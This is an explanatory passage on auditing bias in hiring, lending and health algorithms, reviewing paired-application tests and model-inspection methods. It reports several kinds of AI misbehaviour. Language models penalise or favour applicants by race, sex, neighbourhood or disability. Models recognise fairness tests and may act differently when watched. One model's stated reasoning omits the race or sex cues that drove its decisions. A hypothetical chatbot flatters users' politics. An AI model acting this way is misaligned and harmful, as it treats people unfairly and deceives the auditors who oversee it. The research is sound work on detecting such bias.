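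In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 108 large firms to find out which ones discriminate. They applied to up to 125 jobs per firm, with four pairs of applications per job. Black names reduced the chance that an employer would make contact by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Kline and colleagues classified 23 firms as discriminating against Black names, using a method that limits the expected share of wrongly classified firms among them to 5%. A paired test can therefore identify a particular company as discriminating, but this one needed up to 1,000 applications per company.

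In their results for sex, men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms, larger than for race. Pooling results from several hiring products or language models could hide opposing biases in the same way.

### Language models that screen applicants

Testing software is easier because the auditor can submit exactly the same document under each name, thousands of times, at little cost. An early example is *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues. They obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. As far as they knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate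 applicants, so they built a simple screen by asking language models to rate each candidate from 1 to 5.

They first compared selection rates on the real applications, and the result depended on the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than White applicants when only a 5 counted as a pass, but lower rates when a 4 was enough. Even a clear gap would not have established bias, because the groups might have differed in their qualifications.

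The team therefore made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one drawn at random from three similar Texas universities. They also asked the models to state the race and sex of the invented applicants, and the answers matched the intended ones over 90% of the time in most cases. This check matters because a model that cannot detect race or sex from these changes will appear fair.

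Across eight models, women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than White applicants. In further checks, run only on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the instructions were reworded, when the interviews were left out and when the job was moved to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a larger test modelled on the experiment by Kline and colleagues. They asked 14 models for a yes or no on each candidate in 24,024 invented pairs, using real job advertisements. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, returned yes for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. That is a gap of 2.1 percentage points ((953 − 443) / 24,024), about the same as the large employers' gap. If the name had made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with differing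 answers should have divided about evenly, but the actual division is more than 13 standard deviations from even.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. For sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train out bias after 2023 overshot and then settled towards neutrality. That is plausible for OpenAI's models, but one model is weak evidence about a whole generation.

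### A neighbourhood instead of a name

Some earlier lending tests told the model the applicant's race outright, which a real loan file would rarely do. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, changed the neighbourhood instead. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications that a lender had refused, all from census tracts with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They submitted each one twice, first with its own tract's data and then with data from a mostly White tract with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

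Three of the four small open models tested refused the minority-tract version of an application significantly more often. The largest gap was in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic tracts in New York and 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from White tracts. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in decisions, but when it refused both versions, it usually listed more reasons against the minority-tract one, which would give that applicant more to fix before reapplying. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics did not reliably help.

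These gaps are very large, partly because of the experiment's design. Each model's instructions included the tract's "minority population percentage" as a field in the application, which a careful lender would leave out. The experiment shows how some models respond to a crude racial signal, but it is weaker evidence about subtler ones, such as a postcode. Agarwal and colleagues also changed tract income slightly along with the minority share, so income could explain a small part of the effect.

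### One experiment in hiring, lending and triage

The most careful recent test, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), checks Martin Lukk's finding that language models distributing charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If this pattern held generally, an auditor could get either result by choosing the format.

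Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. They used 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, and submitted each one under 40 names that signalled race and sex. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision (interview, approve or escalate), and ranked cases in groups of four, with ties allowed.

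Some groups of four contained the same application under four different names. In others, the researchers disguised the test by using applications of different quality, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. They also ran a placebo version in which all four names signalled the same race and sex, so any "racial" gap would have to be an artefact.

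Before collecting the data, they planned 36 comparisons, which set Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White names, and women against men, in three domains and three formats. About two of the 36 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they corrected for multiple tests. After the correction, none was significant. In hiring, the yes-or-no format gave an interview rate of 56%, with a gap of 0.2 percentage points between Black and White names. Black names received slightly higher ratings, by about 0.05 points out of 5, in both hiring and lending.

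#### Whether the test could have found a gap

Vohra and Ravikiran tested how small a gap their method could detect by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated gaps of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19, both clearly above zero. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with too much uncertainty to distinguish either from zero. The method therefore works for medium-sized gaps but not for the small ones in dispute.

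They also used equivalence tests, in which the researcher chooses a gap large enough to matter and tests whether the data rule it out. For rankings they chose 0.067 positions, the largest penalty in Lukk's study. The first round of hiring data could not rule out a gap that size. They then collected additional rankings, four times as many as in the first round, and the combined data ruled out a gap of more than 0.052 positions between Black and White names.

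They did not extend the rankings for lending or triage. The smallest gaps the test could reliably detect in those domains were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, roughly 2 and 3.5 times the penalty Lukk reported, so it would probably miss a penalty of that size. The ranking result is therefore conclusive only for hiring. The ratings were more precise, and in all three domains they rule out an advantage as large as the one Lukk reported.

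#### Order effects and test recognition

Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average. Vohra and Ravikiran had balanced the order, so this didn't distort their comparisons, but an auditor who always listed the White name first would mistake the advantage for racial bias.

The models also recognised the obvious tests, in which all four applications were identical except for the name. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. The models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options every time, and gave a similar answer in their own words 89% of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equal in every one of these tests, so the researchers learned nothing about the models' preferences from them.

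The experiment can't determine whether the models hid their bias because they knew someone was watching, or gave equal ranks because that is the correct answer for otherwise identical applications. Concealment is harder to infer because the models also tied every group in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those as fairness tests just as often.

The measured rate of recognition also depended on how the researchers asked. When choosing from the list of options, the models labelled 70% of the disguised groups as fairness tests, but also 74% of the placebo groups, which contained no racial comparison. When answering in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised groups and none of the single applications as fairness tests. Recognition is therefore mainly a problem for tests that show near-identical applications side by side.

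When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions as a check, the models seemed to penalise Black names heavily. The cause was a scheduling error that had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names. The penalty disappeared once the researchers compared names on the same applications. An auditor who tests only part of a balanced set needs to check that the part is also balanced.

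The paper's title overstates its results. Neither the format nor the wording detectably changed the gaps between groups, and the advantage of coming first was not reliably larger than the largest gap.

### Why the studies disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran count at least three earlier studies that found models penalised minority applicants, and two, including the one by Gaebler and colleagues, that found models favoured them. In all of these studies, the models judged candidates one at a time. Such studies differ in at least four ways.

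Results vary by model, as the changes across OpenAI's releases show, and by type of system. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 test by Wilson and Caliskan in which software favored White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. That software matched résumés to jobs by the similarity of their text, which is a different task from answering a question about a candidate.

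The application materials may affect the result even when the model is nearly the same. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated minority teachers higher, while Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo preferred White names for entry-level jobs. Gaebler's team used long, real applications and Gao's team used short, invented profiles, although the two versions of the model may also have differed.

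The signal can have a much larger effect. Llama-3.1-8B had the strongest preference for Black names in the study by Gao and colleagues, at 3.0 points, and the same model produced the 21-point gap against Hispanic neighbourhoods in the mortgage test. The two tests also involved different decisions, so the signal may not fully explain the difference, but nobody could have predicted the second result from the first. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites other research in which dialect alone led models to make racist decisions.

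The format of the test may also affect the result. A 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues found that models favoured some groups when choosing between candidates but penalised the same groups when setting salaries one at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal, but they allowed ties and Lukk did not. Part of Lukk's result may come from forcing the model to rank identical applications.

The disagreement is smaller when recent large models are tested by changing only the name. The measured effects in these tests are at most two or three percentage points, and they favour minority applicants more often than White ones. These results give little reason to expect equally small effects from other signals, or in the older and smaller models that some companies still run.

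### When identical CVs get different scores

Paired tests assume that a system treats the same application in much the same way each time. Privacy International, a campaign group, checked this in January and February 2026 on two commercial hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It created ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then had one staff member apply repeatedly for each role with an unchanged CV (*Technical Annex*, 2026).

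Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that identical CVs received different scores on both platforms. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to determine whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. The group had set the platform to automatically reject candidates who scored below 6 out of 10 and to send those between 6 and 9 to interview. Both platforms also scored generic CVs written by ChatGPT higher than the staff members' own, even though the generic CVs named no employers or universities.

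These results show how a paired test could go wrong. If someone submits the same CV once as Emily and once as Lakisha, and the scores are 7 and 5, the platform might have given Emily a 5 on a second try. The results are not evidence of racial or sex bias, and two people's CVs on free trial accounts can't show how common the problem is.

Random noise of this kind does not bias the average difference, but it increases the number of pairs an auditor needs. If repeated scores for one CV have a standard deviation of one point, the auditor needs 1.96² × 2 / 0.1², or about 770, pairs to measure the average gap to within 0.1 points. The auditor should also submit some pairs with no change at all, to measure how much scores vary from noise alone. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup tested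 a candidate-ranking system and got a borderline warning even for the neutral baseline, which carried no demographic signal.

The preference for ChatGPT's prose creates a separate risk because many auditors now use a language model to write their test CVs. If the model rewrites the whole CV for each name, it may also change the style or the apparent qualifications, and the two CVs then differ in more than the name. Auditors can reduce this risk by generating the CV once and changing only the name.

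Noise does not average out for the applicant, because a person usually applies only once. Someone near the cut-off may lose an interview by chance. A system that does this equally to every group can pass a paired test and still be a poor way to choose staff.

### Class, proxies and the rest of the process

A name may suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between callbacks for a name and the education of mothers who had given it to their children. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in callbacks between names of the same race and sex. This is fairly good evidence that the employers were reacting to race. Language models may have different associations with names, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate class from race. Very distinctive names also represent only some applicants, since many Black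 Americans have names that don't signal race.

A more serious limit is that a paired test leaves every proxy in place. Both versions of a résumé have the same address and job history, so a screen that marks down career breaks will treat them alike and pass, even if it rejects far more women than men among real applicants. Removing names doesn't solve this either. When Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teaching applications, each group's selection rate hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what remained.

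The tests of employers measured real decisions, up to the first contact, whereas most tests of language models examine a prompt that the researchers wrote. An employer's system may read a CV, summarise it, apply its own criteria and pass a shortlist to a recruiter, and bias can enter at any of these steps. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for instance, reports that the evaluative wording of CV summaries varies with the applicant's name, and that this destabilises the hiring decision. A test that examined only the last step, using a fixed summary, would miss this effect.

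An auditor can get closer to real use by testing a commercial product, as Privacy International did, but the product may change before the results appear. Talenteria, replying to the group in *Annex A* (2026), accepted that scores may vary somewhat and said it had since changed its models and scoring method. The company releases a new version about once a month.

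## Model inspection: examining the target, the inputs and the calculation

A paired test can show that changing a name changes the result, but not why. To look for the reason, auditors inspect what the developers trained the model to predict, what information it receives, and how it turns that information into a score.

### The target: predicting cost instead of illness

Developers can only train a model to predict what somebody has recorded, which may differ from what the user cares about. For example, an employer wants people who will do the job well, but its files contain supervisors' ratings.

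The best-known case is a commercial score that American hospitals and insurers use to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

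The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. A score R is unbiased for an outcome Y if the average outcome at each score is the same in both groups, or E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]. The score did not meet this condition for illness, since at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, so this count may understate the gap. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

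The algorithm did not use race, so a paired test that changed only the patient's race would have found no difference in scores. The bias came from the algorithm's target, the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The score was nearly unbiased as a prediction of spending. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. An accurate prediction of spending therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, and an auditor who checked the score only against spending would have passed it.

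To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
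| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made predictions of cost moderately worse. The researchers also simulated a programme that replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is best read as an upper estimate, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, and that information isn't available when a prediction is made.

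Doctors made the final choice, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected little of the bias.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two sides then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include improvements in a later version of the product. The 84% reduction comes from a trial on past data, so it doesn't show that any patient received different care.

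Cost was a defensible target because one aim of the programme was to save money. It was also the usual target in the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so other products probably had the same flaw. An auditor can identify such a mismatch, but somebody still has to decide whether the programme is meant to reduce spending or to treat the sickest patients.

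### The inputs: proxies for race and sex

A proxy, meaning an input that carries information about race or sex, can be as small as one line of a CV. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymised CVs stating membership of a college's alumni network. Some CVs named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White and of broadly similar standing. Language models that screened the CVs favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

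An auditor can look for proxies by trying to predict race or sex from the model's inputs, as Gaebler and colleagues did with the teaching applications. If the prediction succeeds, the inputs contain information about race or sex, but the model might not use it. Even if it does, that is not necessarily wrong, because most useful inputs differ somewhat between groups.

A better check is whether the input predicts the outcome among people of the same group. If postcode predicts missed payments across all applicants, but not among Black or White applicants taken separately, it is useful only as a marker of race. If it also predicts missed payments within each group, the lender has some reason to use it. The auditor can retrain the model without postcode to see how much accuracy would fall and how far the disparity would shrink.

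### Inputs that record a doctor's suspicion

Some inputs record a judgment that the model is supposed to help somebody make. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, may order a lactate test. If the order raises the patient's warning score, the alert only reflects what the doctor already suspected.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely studied warning score. The tests measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; random guessing would give 0.5. An early version of the model had an AUROC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. This fell to 0.47 when the testers left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. The early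 version therefore seems to have had almost no predictive value before staff began to act.

An updated version did much better. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 when the testers also excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The evaluations of the two versions counted predictions differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. But they show that one version's dependence on clinical judgment does not reliably predict another's.

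Hospitals' usual checks would miss this problem. Data leakage checks detect information that was not yet available when the model made its prediction, such as a discharge code, but a test order was already available. Removing test orders from the inputs may not be enough, because staff who are worried about a patient also measure pulse and blood pressure more often.

Yang and colleagues recommend that the auditor first establish when the hospital intends to use the score, then trace how each important input is generated. The auditor should measure performance only on predictions made before a recorded sign of suspicion, and repeat the test with other signs, since doctors may suspect a problem well before they record it. The resulting fall in AUROC does not measure how much of the model's performance comes from clinical judgment, because excluding later predictions also changes the mix of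 patients.

An input of this kind can be legitimate. A hospital has good reason to use test orders to rank patients already under investigation. They are a problem only when the hospital expects the score to find patients nobody has noticed.

### Coefficients, stand-in models and counterfactual explanations

Some models are simple enough to read. In a linear score, each input has a coefficient, which is the number of points one more unit of that input adds while the others stay the same. A large negative coefficient on career breaks would be a good reason to check how the model treats women. Small coefficients are harder to interpret. When two inputs overlap, as income and postcode do, training may divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily, so each can look unimportant even if the information they share strongly affects the score.

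For a more complicated model, an auditor can fit a simpler model to its outputs and examine the simpler model's coefficients. This is useful only if the simpler model closely reproduces the original scores, which the auditor should check separately for each group.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed a decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £4,000 higher. This gives the applicant something specific to dispute. However, many different changes would usually have reversed the decision. The explanation also describes how the model behaves, not what would make the applicant more likely to repay.

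### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Auditors use them to divide a model's output among its inputs. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in that set. The second bracket is therefore the change in output from adding input i. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the result an average over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive.

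Suppose a model predicts the risk that an applicant will miss payments. Its output is 0.2 with no information about the applicant, 0.5 with income alone, 0.4 with postcode alone and 0.6 with both.

| Order | Change from income | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Postcode first | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

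Income accounts for 0.25 of the 0.4 difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the baseline, and postcode accounts for the other 0.15.

Neither number shows that an input causes discrimination. The postcode's credit would be 0.15 whether it is a marker of race or reflects recent job losses in the area. Even income, which seems more neutral, may be low because an employer discriminated against the applicant. The values also describe a single applicant, so they don't show whether the model treats one group worse than another.

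The credit an explanation gives each input also depends on what the auditor substitutes for a missing input. Comparing an applicant with the average applicant gives different credits from comparing them with the average successful applicant. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) warns more generally that explanations can mislead an auditor.

### Auditing a hiring score one decision at a time

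Selection rates can show that a hiring system disadvantages women, but not which women it rejected unfairly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method for finding them. The auditor separates merits, such as education, from protected traits and their close proxies. For each candidate, the auditor changes the protected inputs to those of a favoured group, runs the scorer again, records the difference in score and flags the decision if it changes. The auditor then uses Shapley values, computed on a linear approximation of the scorer, to divide the difference among the protected inputs.

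Without access to a commercial hiring system, Barach trained simple models on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. The flaws of these datasets as evidence also apply here. In the Adult test, a high income stood for being a successful candidate. The method flagged 8.0% of decisions. In 0.9% of all decisions, a rejected candidate would have succeeded with the favoured group's traits.

One such candidate's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the change. The stand-in attributed 9.8 points of the difference to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to only 21.5 of the 38 points because a linear stand-in describes a non-linear scorer imperfectly. The 38-point total is reliable because it comes from the scorer itself, but the breakdown the candidate would receive leaves out more than two-fifths of the effect.

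Barach's main results are less impressive than they look, because the two runs that measure the size of a score change also reveal whether the decision flips. Barach reports that the size of the change predicts which decisions will flip with an AUROC of 0.963, against 0.672 for a prediction based on group membership, but after the two runs there is nothing left to predict. Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes would find 55% of the harmed candidates, but a reviewer could instead go straight to the 0.9% of decisions that the method has already identified.

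When Barach reversed every flagged decision in the Adult test, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Education and working hours, which the method counted as merits, accounted for much of the remaining disparity. This kind of audit can detect only the influence of proxies the auditor has listed.

### Race and sex inside language models

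A language model has too many coefficients to read one by one, so researchers study its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a text. Some concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers. To find a direction for race, researchers can average the activations for applications with Black names, do the same for White names, and subtract one average from the other. They then alter the activations along that direction and check whether the model's decisions change, because a model may represent information without using it.

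In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used a related method on two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Both made racially biased decisions on invented job and university applications. Instructions not to discriminate were unreliable. One more than doubled Gemma's measure of bias in hiring, and others made it reject everyone. Nguyen and Tan then searched the activations for the part that represented race. Replacing that part with its average across applicants reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. But the correction could fail when they changed the layout of the application or stated the applicant's race outright, so an auditor can't assume that a representation found with one prompt will work with another.

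Karvonen and Marks had more success with larger models. They changed each list of activations v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where u is the direction for race or sex, v·u is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Every applicant therefore ends up at the same midpoint.

The researchers first tested the models without this change, always with an instruction to avoid bias. In simple tests, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points. When the researchers added details about the employer, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Every significant gap favoured Black candidates or women. The change reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually to below one. It also worked on the college test, although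 the researchers had derived the direction for race from a separate set of invented cases. However, it lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

Karvonen and Marks also read the reasoning that one commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote before each decision. They looked at 63 CVs for which the model's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the reasoning mentioned either.

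#### When the inside differs but the decisions do not

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in models' activations that represents a person's expertise, by comparing activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for beginners' statements. In a hiring test on three small models, activation along this direction differed by the candidate's race and sex, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Altering this activation changed decisions. In Gemma-2-2B, strengthening it raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and weakening it lowered the rate to 24.8%.

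In Fuentes and Mueller's experiment, a large artificial change in the signal altered decisions, but the natural difference between groups had no detectable effect. They conclude that tests of behaviour can miss hidden biases, which other prompts or further training might bring out. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't show it happening. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the signal may not mean the same thing in every model. An auditor who finds a difference in the signal between groups has good reason to run more tests, but doesn't yet have evidence that anyone has been discriminated against.

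#### Tracing a bias to training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, used model inspection to investigate where a bias comes from. They tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, with race, sex and disability stated outright. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

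The researchers then compared ten of these models with their versions from before instruction training. The training had increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%. These effects had been very small before the training, as had the weights given to qualifications, which rose by 235% to 352%. The disability penalty therefore grew less than the influence of qualifications, and part of its growth may have occurred because the models had started to respond to the whole application.

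The training data are public for one model family, Olmo 3. Of the examples about safety, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.1% race and 5.8% sex. The gap was wider in examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 40% less often than race. In the largest Olmo 3 model, training had moved the representation of disability towards rejection, and those of race and sex towards hiring. The data may therefore have caused the difference, but a comparison of three groups can't establish this. A stronger test would be to add examples about disability, retrain the model and see whether the penalty shrinks.

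### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a system's outputs. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may miss rare failures, and the results depend on which inputs they thought to try. Outputs also don't show which component caused a problem, so they give little help in fixing it. The paper recommends giving auditors access to the model's internal workings and to what it calls "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

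It illustrates the benefit with a chatbot that may adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Sample conversations can reveal this behaviour but can't rule it out. If an auditor could not infer a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers this way. The same reasoning applies to race in a hiring model, although the studies above suggest that an auditor could infer race from the activations of most language models.

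Companies object to model inspection mainly because it could expose trade secrets. Cen and Alur describe the training procedure as arguably a commercial system's most valuable intellectual property, and note that California's privacy law does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in its risk assessments. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without taking a copy. They could run their analyses remotely on the company's servers or work in a secure room on its premises, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Companies can also admit outside researchers voluntarily, as the hiring software company pymetrics did. Trade secrecy is therefore a better reason to control auditors' access than to refuse it, though the choice of auditor matters more when access is controlled.

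The effort that inspection requires is a more serious concern. Cen and Alur note that a test based on outputs needs less technical skill, works on different products and remains usable when the developer redesigns the model. Inspection has to start again with each design. But an auditor with limited access can need more cases. In one experiment on US census data, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports that an auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions needed 2,349 cases on average to judge a model's gap in selection rates. An auditor who also saw logits, the raw scores behind the predictions, needed 708. The audit with logits measured a substitute for the gap in decisions, so its evidence was somewhat less direct.

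The third reply is that inspecting a model does not show its effects. An auditor may know every coefficient in a hospital score and still not know whether doctors follow it or patients benefit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

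The two sides partly agree. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than the ability to query a system, such as when a court must consider what the developer intended. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny required. The strongest examples Casper and colleagues give involve large general-purpose models with an enormous range of possible inputs, and the case for examining activations is weaker for a credit score with thirty inputs.

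For a score of that kind, documents and records may be more useful than the model's internal numbers. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the flaw in the hospital algorithm by learning its target and comparing its scores with patients' later health. The hospital, as a customer, held the records they needed, and they finished the analysis without the manufacturer's help.

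## Searching for a less discriminatory lending model

The researchers who audited the hospital score reduced its bias by changing the outcome it predicted. Lenders can't do this as easily, because they need to know who will repay. Auditors of lending models therefore look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that predicts default about as well but has a smaller gap in approval rates between groups.

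### The legal test

The search comes from US disparate-impact law, under which a policy can be illegal if it disadvantages one group without good reason, even if nobody intended it to. The Supreme Court established the principle for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the three steps that courts generally follow:

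1. The claimant shows that a policy disadvantages a protected group, usually with a statistic such as the gap in selection rates.
2. The defendant shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant shows that the defendant could have met that need with a less harmful policy, without undue hardship.

A claimant who fails at the last step loses the case.

For decades, federal regulators applied a similar test to lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers all kinds of credit, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The government abandoned that reading of ECOA in 2026, but lenders can still face such claims under other laws.

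### How the search works

The auditor first chooses a measure of predictive quality, such as AUROC, which here measures how well the model ranks borrowers who defaulted above those who repaid. Before seeing any results, the auditor also decides how much predictive quality the lender can reasonably give up.

The next step is to train many candidate models. The auditor can leave out some inputs, change the training settings, or add a fairness penalty. With a penalty, training minimises

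prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ sets how heavily the gap counts. Race enters this calculation during training, but the finished model does not need to know an applicant's race.

The auditor then plots each candidate's accuracy against its impact ratio and discards any model that another one beats on both. The remaining models form a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the lender's current model is on the curve, narrowing the gap will mean losing some accuracy, but if it is well short of the curve, the lender could have had a smaller gap without losing any.

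Finally, the auditor tests the chosen model on fresh data, because some candidates will have looked good by luck. In this invented example, the auditor set a tolerance of 0.010 in AUROC and tried three alternatives.

| Model | AUROC | White approvals | Black approvals | Impact ratio | AUROC, fresh data | Impact ratio, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.780 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 0.768 | 0.71 |
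| A: two inputs removed | 0.776 | 59% | 46% | 0.78 | 0.764 | 0.77 |
| B: light penalty | 0.772 | 58% | 51% | 0.88 | 0.754 | 0.82 |
| C: heavy penalty | 0.755 | 56% | 53% | 0.95 | – | – |

Model C loses 0.025 and fails immediately. Model B also fails because it is 0.014 worse than the current model on fresh data, although it looks best on the original data. Model A passes, and on the original figures it would approve 400 more of every 10,000 Black applicants. The auditor would have chosen B with a tolerance of 0.015 and found no alternative with a tolerance of 0.002.

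All these models learn only from people who received loans, so their accuracy for applicants the lender refused is unknown.

### Estimating race from surname and address

Mortgage lenders ask applicants about race because federal law requires them to report it. For most other consumer loans, federal rules generally forbid the question, so auditors have to estimate the answer. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

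P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White. If a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's area, the odds that the applicant is Black are four to one, an estimated probability of 80%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race.

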